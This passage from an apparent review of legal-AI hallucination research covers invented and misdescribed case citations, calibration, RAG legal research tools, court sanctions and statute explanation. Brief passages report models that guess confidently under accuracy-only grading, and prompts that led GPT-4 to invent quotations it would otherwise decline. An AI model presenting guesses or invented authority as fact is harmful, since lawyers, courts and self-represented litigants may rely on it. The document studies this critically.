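- Two questions have only two possible answers, so rates of 45% to 50% are barely better than tossing a coin.
- The 8% for what happened to Supreme Court cases afterwards is almost certainly too low. GPT-4 tended to say that the litigation ended there, and repeating this each time produces no contradiction even when the case went back to a lower court.

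Some evidence shows how far the lower bounds fall short. *Who Checks the Citations?* later compared 300 of the models' statements of holdings with the opinions, favoring statements that had passed the contradiction test. The test had cleared 115 of the 300, but only 42 were right.

The quotation task shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on whether the model answers at all. The table's figures for this task come from prompts that included three worked examples. Without the examples, GPT-4's hallucination rate for quotations from appeals court decisions was 0.1% instead of 64%. GPT-4 probably declined to quote in most cases when it had no examples, and the examples led it to supply something, since they can't have erased what it had learned of the opinions. Dahl and colleagues counted refusals as free of hallucination. They describe refusals as rare across the study as a whole, but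 this result suggests that a small change of prompt can lead a model to invent a quotation it would otherwise have declined to give.

Error rates also varied with the case. Across all the models and the tasks with known answers, they were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for district courts, although GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on citations. Among the regional appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and well on the Second, which includes New York. They did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which surprised Dahl and colleagues because lawyers consider it especially influential. Within the Supreme Court, error rates for three of the four models dropped sharply for the most prominent tenth of cases, as measured by how other decisions cite them. The models made the fewest errors on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and the most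 on the oldest and newest decisions.

Most of this fits the idea that models make more errors on facts that are rare in their training text, though Dahl and colleagues did not count how often each case appeared there. But the theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text cannot be the whole explanation. Supreme Court decisions appear in reports, textbooks and later opinions, so hardly any can appear only once, and GPT-4 still got 69% of their citations wrong. Limited capacity or a tendency to guess would explain those errors better.

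Wrong answers would do less harm if models had low confidence in them. To measure confidence, Dahl and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question and calculated the share that agreed with the model's main answer. They then compared confidence with accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the calibration error for that group is 0.20. The average error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident.

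A model can be inaccurate and still have a low calibration error. PaLM 2 was wrong almost every time it was asked for the citation of an appeals court decision, but its calibration error was only 0.004 because its answers kept changing. A user who repeated the question would soon have become suspicious. GPT-4 was wrong 80% of the time when it named the author of a Supreme Court opinion, and its calibration error was about 0.45, which means that it often repeated the same wrong name and asking again would not have exposed the mistake.

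All 14 tasks concerned cases, but invented rules also appear in court submissions. Charlotin lists three fabricated "legal norms" in a lawyer's submissions in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith*, a May 2026 case in England. The lawyer was publicly admonished and referred to the solicitors' regulator.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

The models that Dahl and colleagues tested are now old, and many people expect better models to stop inventing citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested this in *Who Checks the Citations?* by giving the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had at some point been the default for free ChatGPT users.

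They started from real court filings that contained invented citations and worked backwards to prompts that might have produced them. One prompt describes a woman whom a judge has refused to excuse from court fees. It sets out her family's finances and asks for a formal objection that cites relevant cases. The models generated more than 8,000 citations in total, or about 11 per document, and the researchers looked them all up in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. For example, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

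About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, then rose, reaching 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between these GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 rates is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001).

The 25% for GPT-3.5 is lower than the 64% to 94% that Dahl and colleagues found when they gave the same family of models a case name and asked for the citation. Dahl and colleagues chose cases at random, so many were obscure, whereas here GPT-3.5 chose the cases itself and mostly picked landmarks. Half of the cases it cited had been cited more than 500 times. A model that sticks to famous cases will invent less, but its document may be less useful to someone whose problem doesn't resemble one.

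These results show that a new model doesn't always invent fewer citations than the last. They are still consistent with a long-term decline, since GPT-5.1's rate is only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. Any further conclusions depend on details of the experiment.

The description of the experiment does not say whether the models could search the web. If they couldn't, 6.57% is the rate for answers given without search, and someone using ChatGPT with search might see fewer inventions. If they could, the figure is more worrying, because the models had a means of checking their answers. Search would not remove the problem entirely. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model graded only on right answers still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

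The definition of a false citation leaves out real cases that don't support the sentence they are attached to, so a model could score 0% and still misstate the law in every paragraph. It also counts ordinary slips. Liu and colleagues found some in briefs that human lawyers had filed before 2022, such as "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". GPT-4o's 1.23% should therefore be compared with the human rate of such slips, which the experiment did not measure but which is presumably above zero.

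Newer models also cite more cases per document, which the rate per citation doesn't reflect. If, hypothetically, a GPT-3.5 document had five citations and a GPT-5.1 document had 20, each would contain about 1.3 false ones on average, despite the large difference in rates, but the person checking the newer document would have four times as many citations to look up. Newer models also cite less famous cases, which are harder to verify without a paid database. Citing less famous cases doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o models had the widest range of cases and the lowest error rates.

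Finally, all eight models came from one company, and a free default is not necessarily the best model available. The experiment provides little evidence about the stronger models that a law firm might pay for, or about any model released in 2026.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions offer some indirect evidence about 2026. Charlotin's database covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026 and 1,522 at the end of that month. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23.

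Liu and colleagues, who combined this database with their own research earlier in the year, concluded that the number of such filings was growing steadily. But their graph plots a cumulative total, which can only go up. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The total is still growing, and the 1,390 cases from 2026 already exceed the 944 from all earlier years, but the quarterly peak may have passed.

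The decline is probably smaller than it looks. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and recent decisions take time to reach the database. The database grew by 812 cases between the end of May and November 23, but only 493 cases date from the last two quarters, so Charlotin was still adding decisions from earlier months. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The number of cases would also fall if lawyers checked their work more carefully, or if judges no longer thought invented citations worth mentioning.

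The database shows that invented citations keep reaching courts, and what happens when judges notice them. It cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain one, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many inventions go unnoticed. Many entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Coverage is better for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The total also depends on the rules for inclusion. For example, a separate British list, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October by counting suspected as well as confirmed ones.

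The entries are also a poor guide to which tools are at fault. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and only 117 of them named a tool. ChatGPT was named most often, but products made for lawyers appeared too. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves. Someone in Dana's position may have no lawyer to catch an invented case and no subscription to look it up.

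Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a problem, and now thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right about invented citations, given how many documents courts receive. But a filing that cites only real cases can still be wrong about what they say.

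## Real sources cited for things they do not say

A RAG tool draws its citations from a database, so it should rarely cite a case that does not exist, but it can still cite a real case for a point the case does not support. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), looking citations up in a database largely solves the problem of fake ones, but current models still struggle to check whether a real case supports a statement. Even GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, missed 40% of the mismatches between a statement and the exact passage cited for it in court opinions.

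### How a search-based answer goes wrong

Suppose Dana asks a legal research tool whether the landlord owes anything for returning the deposit late. Errors can occur both when the tool searches its database and when the model writes the answer.

The search can fetch a document that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. A search by embeddings returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so an article about marinas' mooring deposits might rank above section 12, which doesn't mention boats. Magesh and colleagues asked about an airline that wanted a court to dismiss a wrongful death claim after a plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but the tool retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have identified the legal issue before searching.

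A document on the right subject can also come from the wrong court or the wrong year. The old version of section 12 differs from the current one by a single number, so both match a question about deposits almost equally well. A neighboring state's decision on houseboats might match Dana's question better than *Moss* does. To choose correctly, the tool needs information that may not be in the passage, such as which court decided the case and how later courts treated it. In the 2024 tests, one tool answered a question about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004 with a case about deadlines in the tax court. The researchers could not tell whether the passage given to the model lacked the key information or the model failed to use it.

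Even with the right document in its prompt, the model can misread it. Judicial opinions contain much besides the holding, including both sides' arguments, the lower court's decision and sometimes a dissent. If the software passes on only an extract, the model may receive a paragraph from the dissent in *Moss* without the heading that identifies it. When a special rule conflicts with a general one, as the 60-day appeal deadline does with the 30-day one, the model's training data probably contained far more text about the general rule. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the model may then follow its training over the document.

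Some questions have no answer in the database because no court has decided them. A similarity search will usually return its closest matches anyway, and the model can then cite them even though they don't answer the question.

### Three research tools in the spring of 2024

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions to find out how often such failures happen in commercial products. They registered the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before testing, so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. (They had already tried one of them, about abortion law.)

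| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors in deciding whether copying is fair use? |
| Specific to a court or date | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

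The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They tested Westlaw's tool in late May 2024 and the other systems in March and April, so the results describe old versions.

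People with legal training graded every answer by hand for correctness and groundedness, as defined earlier. *Trust But Verify*, in the newsletter AI for Lawyers, lists the resulting shares for all four systems. The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers and gives hallucinated answers as a share of the rest.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
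|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI performed best however the results are interpreted. Ask Practical Law AI matched its hallucination rate only by giving incomplete answers to most questions. When it gave a full answer, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4. With 202 questions, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way on a rate of 17%, and six or seven on a rate of 33%, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to attribute to chance.

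The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth grader, who had seen only the written instructions, relabeled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two graders was good for legal grading (kappa = 0.77), but they still disagreed on one answer in seven.

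The grading was also strict, since any false statement, even one irrelevant to the question, made an answer incorrect. Ten of the questions asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American guide, and an answer that left out the court or was off by one year counted as a hallucination. Those ten questions could have added at most five percentage points to any system's rate.

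Strict grading penalizes long answers because they contain more statements that could be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were spread evenly through the text, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26% with answers as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' rates. Longer answers are still a drawback, since a lawyer has to check every statement in them.

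Magesh and colleagues also judged what had contributed to each hallucination by comparing the answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, statute or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
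| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Going along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinations, and they make Westlaw's search look better than it was. Across all 202 questions, poor search contributed to a hallucination about 8% of the time for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed about 5% of the time for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. The two search systems were about equally good, and nearly all the difference between the tools came from what the model did with the retrieved documents. The attributions are rough because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received.

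The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favors the commercial tools because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and to hedge only when necessary, which may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Westlaw's tool appears to have used GPT-4 as well, so comparing its 33% hallucination rate with GPT-4's 43% is the closest the study comes to testing what retrieval adds. The difference suggests that retrieval prevented some hallucinations, but not most of them.

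Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose, and they do not present their hallucination rates as estimates for everyday use. They were testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as some of the marketing claimed, and a hard test is fair for that purpose. The tools did best on questions with false premises and worse on the kinds of question that lawyers research.

### Five ways to misread a real source

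Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan, although the Supreme Court held the opposite. The case concerned how much restitution a man who had obtained mortgages by fraud owed the banks. Restitution is the bank's loss minus the value of "any part of the property" that the bank gets back. The Court decided that the "property" was the money the banks had lent, so taking possession of the houses used as collateral did not count as getting part of it back.

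The tool also stated the opposite of the holding in several other cases, and two of them suggest how this can happen. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, an Alaska case about a misdiagnosis, and *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case about a ban on running a grocery store, the appeals court overturned the trial court, but the tool reported the trial court's view as the result. An appeals court normally describes the lower court's decision before explaining what is wrong with it, so a model that relies on that description will report the opposite of what the appeals court held.

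A tool can also mistake a party's position for the court's. In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, the Tenth Circuit rejected a defendant's argument that a federal sentencing statute was unconstitutional. Westlaw's tool cited the case as recognizing that the statute was unconstitutional. The opinion discussed a Supreme Court decision against one application of one subsection, so the word "unconstitutional" and the statute's number probably appeared close together. In another case, the maker of the online game Second Life had announced that it would recognize players' rights in what they created, and the tool attributed this to the court.

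Other errors get the hierarchy of courts wrong. One answer from Westlaw's tool described *Davis v. State*, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision, as reversing *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and *Davis* doesn't mention *Millbrook*. An American lawyer would spot this mistake without opening either case, but a tenant like Dana might not.

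Lexis+ AI made a less obvious mistake about *Arturo D.*, a California case that allowed police to search a car for identification papers without a warrant if the driver failed to produce any. The tool presented this rule as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. Because *Lopez* itself was still good law, checking its status would not have revealed the mistake, and users would have had to read the case to find it.

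The last of the five errors is closer to fabrication. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of Bankruptcy Rule 4007 that makes certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late filing even if nobody objects. The rule is real but has no such paragraph. The idea seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the tool had retrieved. That decision's view is probably wrong too, given the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling in *Kontrick v. Ryan*.

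Westlaw's tool sometimes made errors by relying on an overruled case that it didn't cite. The researchers think the software may have added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, this safety feature removed the citation but left the bad law in the answer, which made the statements most likely to be false the hardest to check.

The correct answer to a legal question can also change after a tool is tested. Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts in the Fifth Circuit could enforce a gun ban on people under domestic violence restraining orders, but it cited an article that reported the opposite. The answer was wrong in the spring of 2024. That June, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit and upheld the ban, so the same answer would now be right, although the cited article would still contradict it.

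### How the vendors replied

LexisNexis objected that the researchers had not contacted it, and Jeff Pfeifer told the legal news service Law360 that the company's own data "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination" (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). Thomson Reuters also reported lower rates in its internal tests and offered to help Stanford develop benchmarks, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

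These replies are hard to assess because the companies did not publish the data. Their internal figures may be accurate without contradicting the study, since both companies tended to use "hallucination" more narrowly than the researchers did. The lack of contact matters little, because customers don't consult the manufacturer before asking a research tool a question either.

Thomson Reuters complained, with more justification, that the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the main Westlaw product. But the company had refused the researchers access to that product three times. It granted access after the first results came out. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

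The strongest objection to the study now is its age. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, then an assistant called Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. LLRX therefore recommends reading the study with caution in 2026. The study passed peer review and appeared in a journal in 2025, which confirms the quality of the work but doesn't show that its numbers still apply. The "17% to 33%" that some people quote as the current error rate of legal AI comes from a test of products from early 2024. The companies could settle the matter by letting outsiders test the new products and publish the results.

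### Later tests of legal research tools

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, a RAG tool for lawyers; with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that had no legal database; or with no AI. Both systems improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of between 50% and 130%. o1-preview produced deeper analysis.

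The researchers found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, four in the work done without AI, and 11 in the work done with o1-preview, according to vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, a press release from the company that made Vincent AI, which quotes the study. The difference between three and four means nothing, and the one between three and 11 is only suggestive. If the groups handed in equal amounts of work and the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three to 11 about 6% of the time. The sample was modest, with 127 students according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) and 137 according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, which describes the study's published version.

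Unlike the rates of Magesh and colleagues, these counts cover what the students handed in, after any checking, so they don't show how many errors the tools made. The four hallucinations from students without AI show that people misreport the law too, which the 2024 study could not measure because it had no human group. Both tools were 2024 versions. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access, but Schwarcz and colleagues received no money from either company.

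The company Vals AI tested newer products in July 2025 and published the results that October as *VLAIR* (2025). It compared three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web, and with lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Six large law firms helped write the 200 questions and model answers, though Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

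The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT and the legal tools both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the legal tools scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. Most participants did worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, losing 14 points on average, although there were only 14 such questions.

A score of 80% for accuracy does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. The graders gave up to three points for accuracy, three for sources and two for presentation, and the overall score combined them:

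> score = 50% × (accuracy ÷ 3) + 40% × (sources ÷ 3) + 10% × (presentation ÷ 2)

Suppose a tool gives Dana a correct, well-written answer that cites *Moss* but also cites a case that doesn't support the answer. The answer gets full marks for accuracy and presentation but only one point out of three for sources, for a total score of 73%. Magesh and colleagues would have labeled the same answer hallucinated if the bad citation was attached to a key statement. A correct answer that relied partly on superseded law could score 87%. An average of 74% to 78% is therefore compatible with either a low hallucination rate or quite a high one.

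The lawyers scored lower, but they tended to write short answers, which lost points for leaving out parts of the model answer. They also received fewer zeros than the AI products and understood some questions better. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized the vocabulary of securities law and got full marks. Some of the AI products took it to be about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. This is the same kind of mistake as retrieving patent cases for a question about a plane crash.

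Vals AI made the search easier by telling the products which jurisdiction's law to use. The study's main weakness is who took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Participants could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores may make legal research products look better than they are. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

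Many newer research tools are agents, which run a series of searches instead of one. *LawCompass* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a planning agent splits a complex question into three to five smaller ones, and other agents search for sources on each and summarize what they find. A final agent merges the summaries, removes duplicate sources, attaches the citations and writes a report. More searching should make the tool less likely to miss *Moss*. But if one agent summarizes the dissent as the holding, the error will reach the report unless the final agent checks the summary against the opinion.

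Researchers have begun to build tests for these systems. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tests the citations in long Chinese legal research reports, and Zhou and colleagues have tested legal agents. Neither test can give an error rate for an American product such as CoCounsel Legal, though a court has described what one lawyer's use of CoCounsel produced.

### Misdescribed cases in court

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a defendant appealed a sentence that had been lengthened because of a leadership role in drug trafficking. The judges noticed that the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited, although all three sources, two cases and the commentary to the sentencing guidelines, were real.

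The brief also misdescribed both cases. It claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did throw out an increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

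The lawyer admitted that a member of staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft. He spent six hours adding to it but did not check the authorities properly. The court held that citing real cases "does not absolve him". It refused to pay for the work, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client had to wait while a new lawyer restarted the appeal.

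*Farris* shows that a leading vendor's product, which the lawyer's office acquired in August 2025, could still contribute after that date to the kind of errors seen in 2024. It does not show how often this happens. The lawyer was using the tool to draft a brief rather than to answer a research question, and the opinion does not reproduce the original draft.

False paraphrases are harder to find than false quotations, because anyone with the opinion open can search for a quoted sentence. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the other side complained about invented quotations in a brief that a lawyer had revised with an AI tool. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

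Court records do not yet show how common misdescribed cases are compared with invented ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by June 5, 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations and Westlaw had put them on 797, but these totals combine all types of suspect citation. LexisNexis plans to label each type, including a fictional holding attributed to a real case. Both databases have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one printed at the same volume and page, so a reader who clicked to check the citation would have found a real opinion about something else.

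## Explaining and interpreting the words of a statute

Legislatures write statutes for situations that have not happened yet, so they use general words and leave the courts to decide the unclear cases. An ordinance that bans "vehicles" from a park plainly covers cars. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the question of whether it also covers an ambulance as its example of a hard case. The word "dwelling" in section 12 is open-textured in the same way. *Moss* settled whether it covers moored houseboats, but not whether it covers, say, a converted bus.

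A lawyer whose client rents a converted bus could ask a model how Arden's courts have explained "dwelling", and check the answer against the law reports. The lawyer could also ask whether a converted bus is a dwelling. No court has decided that, so the model would have to interpret the word itself. Researchers have tested models on both tasks and found different problems with each.

### Reporting what courts have said

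In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain 42 phrases from the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes. Half of the explanations were closed-book, meaning the prompt gave only the phrase, the provision it comes from, and an instruction to explain how courts had used it. For the other half, the researchers added sentences from court opinions that mention the phrase. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence and a ten-sentence explanation of each phrase with both types of prompt, for a total of 168 explanations.

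One of the phrases was "navigation equipment", from a provision (46 U.S.C. § 70001) that lets the government require ships to install it. According to GPT-4's short closed-book explanation, courts had generally read the phrase broadly, to include radar and electronic charts, but according to the long one, courts had not considered it much. These two accounts of the same case law are hard to reconcile, and their citations also differ.

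| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *United States v. Evergreen International S.A.* | *United States v. Evergreen Int'l Corp.* |
| Volume and page | 531 F.3d 321 | 531 F. Supp. 2d 240 |
| Court | Fourth Circuit | Eastern District of New York |
| Year | 2008 | 2008 |

GPT-4 probably produced the same name, volume number and year twice and completed the citation differently each time. The two citations do not look like stages of one case, since an appeal from a federal court in New York would go to the Second Circuit. They could be separate cases about similarly named companies that happen to share a volume number and a year, but this is less likely. A user who saw only one explanation would not have had the mismatch as a clue.

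Two legal scholars compared the 84 pairs of explanations. They saw each pair in random order, without knowing how GPT-4 had produced either one, and chose the better explanation (or neither) on five criteria:

- factuality, or how accurately it represents what courts have said
- clarity
- relevance
- information richness, which covers depth and nuance
- on-pointedness, or how well it keeps to the phrase

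They also looked up every case cited.

The scholars tended to prefer the explanations based on retrieved sentences on all five criteria. The closed-book versions did best on clarity, where the scholars sometimes preferred them, but they were never preferred on factuality. Most of the closed-book citations were real, which surprised the researchers, but the scholars could not find several of the cases, and some of the real ones were irrelevant or misdescribed by GPT-4. The scholars found no invented or misdescribed cases in the explanations based on retrieved sentences. Savelka and colleagues concluded that retrieval "appears to eliminate the issue of hallucination".

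This result is much better than the one Magesh and colleagues got from commercial retrieval tools a year later, probably mainly because this experiment did not involve a search. Savelka and colleagues started with 26,959 sentences that people had already sorted by their value for interpreting each phrase, and gave GPT-4 only the 1,853 rated "high value". The experiment therefore shows what GPT-4 could do with the output of an ideal search system. Even that output had gaps, since "leadership role in an organization" had no high-value sentences, compared with 402 for "fermented liquor".

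GPT-4's explanations still included unsuitable law. They often cited state cases to explain a federal phrase. One used a sentence from a dissent, and another relied on a very old case that a court had since overturned. Some sentences used the right phrase but were about a different law. This seems true of the sample sentence that Savelka and colleagues print for "navigation equipment". It describes a provision whose "Navigation Equipment" subsection requires tankers to carry GPS receivers and two radar systems, which does not match § 70001. The people who sorted the sentences had rated how well each one explained a phrase, which a sentence can do without being good federal law.

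Savelka and colleagues reasonably attribute these errors to the search component, since GPT-4 accurately summarized what it received. But an explanation that presents a dissent as the law is still a hallucination by Magesh and colleagues' definition. The conclusion about retrieval therefore holds only if "hallucination" means invention or conflict with the prompt.

The grading also had weaknesses. Both scholars were co-authors of the paper, and only one of them judged each phrase, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. Agreement matters more for criteria like nuance than for whether a case exists, which leaves little room for opinion. Finding no errors in 84 explanations is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.5%, or higher if the short and long explanations of a phrase tended to share errors.

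*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) presents a more recent system that uses earlier cases to generate an explanation of a term and conditions for applying the term. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the system's developers report that it performs about as well as human experts, but they did not test whether rewording the request changes the explanation.

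### Explaining a statute to the public

Unlike Savelka and colleagues, who wanted explanations for lawyers, *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) tested explanations for people without legal training. It used 60 articles from Vietnam's Penal Code, Civil Code and Land Law, chosen because they were hard to explain, such as those with several exceptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1 each received the text of every article and had to explain it in simple terms, with a practical example. Each model did this twice, which produced 480 explanations.

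Five law students marked the errors, using a list of nine types. Two of them checked each explanation independently (kappa = 0.72), and the group then settled the disagreements.

| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a core element | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Leaves out an exception | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Fabricates information or consequences | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
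| Misinterprets a legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplifies | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignores another article that the text refers to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts itself | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Gives an irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Gives an example with the wrong result | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |

The models made these errors even with the right text in the prompt. Only 71 of the 594 errors (12%) were fabrications, which Le calls "hallucination". The most common error, with 110 instances, was an example that reached the wrong legal result. For example, a model explaining section 12 might state the 30-day limit correctly, then describe a landlord who has to pay double after returning a deposit in 25 days. Le concludes that the models were better at rephrasing rules than at applying them.

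The students also rated the explanations for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude 3 Opus got the highest average score, 4.71, even though it made the most errors. One reason may be that the example counted for only 10% of the score. An explanation with the lowest mark for its example and full marks otherwise would still have scored 4.6. But this weighting does not explain why Grok-1 scored only 4.39, even though the students found that it never left out a core element or misinterpreted a term. The scores and error counts are so inconsistent with each other that neither is a safe basis for ranking the models.

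All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are also a poor guide to current models. Le notes that practicing lawyers might have noticed errors that the students missed, and that prompts with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step might have prevented some errors.

### The case for asking a model what a word means

The lawyer with the converted bus has no earlier ruling to report. American judges in this position often look for a word's "ordinary meaning", or how ordinary speakers of English would understand it. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful method. In practice, judges mostly rely on dictionaries and their own intuition, and occasionally use surveys or corpora (large searchable collections of text).

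In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit suggested adding chatbots to these tools. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the two cases in which he tried them. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor, James Snell, installed an in-ground trampoline, and a girl allegedly hit her face on its wooden surround. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping". After hours with dictionaries and other sources, Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and it replied that it could be. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was more equivocal.

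The majority decided the case based on Snell's insurance application, in which he had said that he did not build playground equipment. Newsom discussed the chatbots' answers only in a separate concurrence, where he described himself as "a pretty firm 'maybe'" on the use of chatbots.

The second case, *United States v. Deleon*, concerned a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of that phrase. The 30 answers varied in wording, but nearly all involved physical force or a physical barrier, which suggests that pointing a gun is not enough. The court nevertheless ruled that the cashier had been restrained, because its precedents required it to.

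Newsom's argument from the two opinions goes roughly like this:

1. Courts should usually give the words of a legal text their ordinary meaning.
2. Models train on an enormous variety of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so their training reflects how ordinary people use words.
3. A model can therefore give useful information about ordinary usage when someone asks it.
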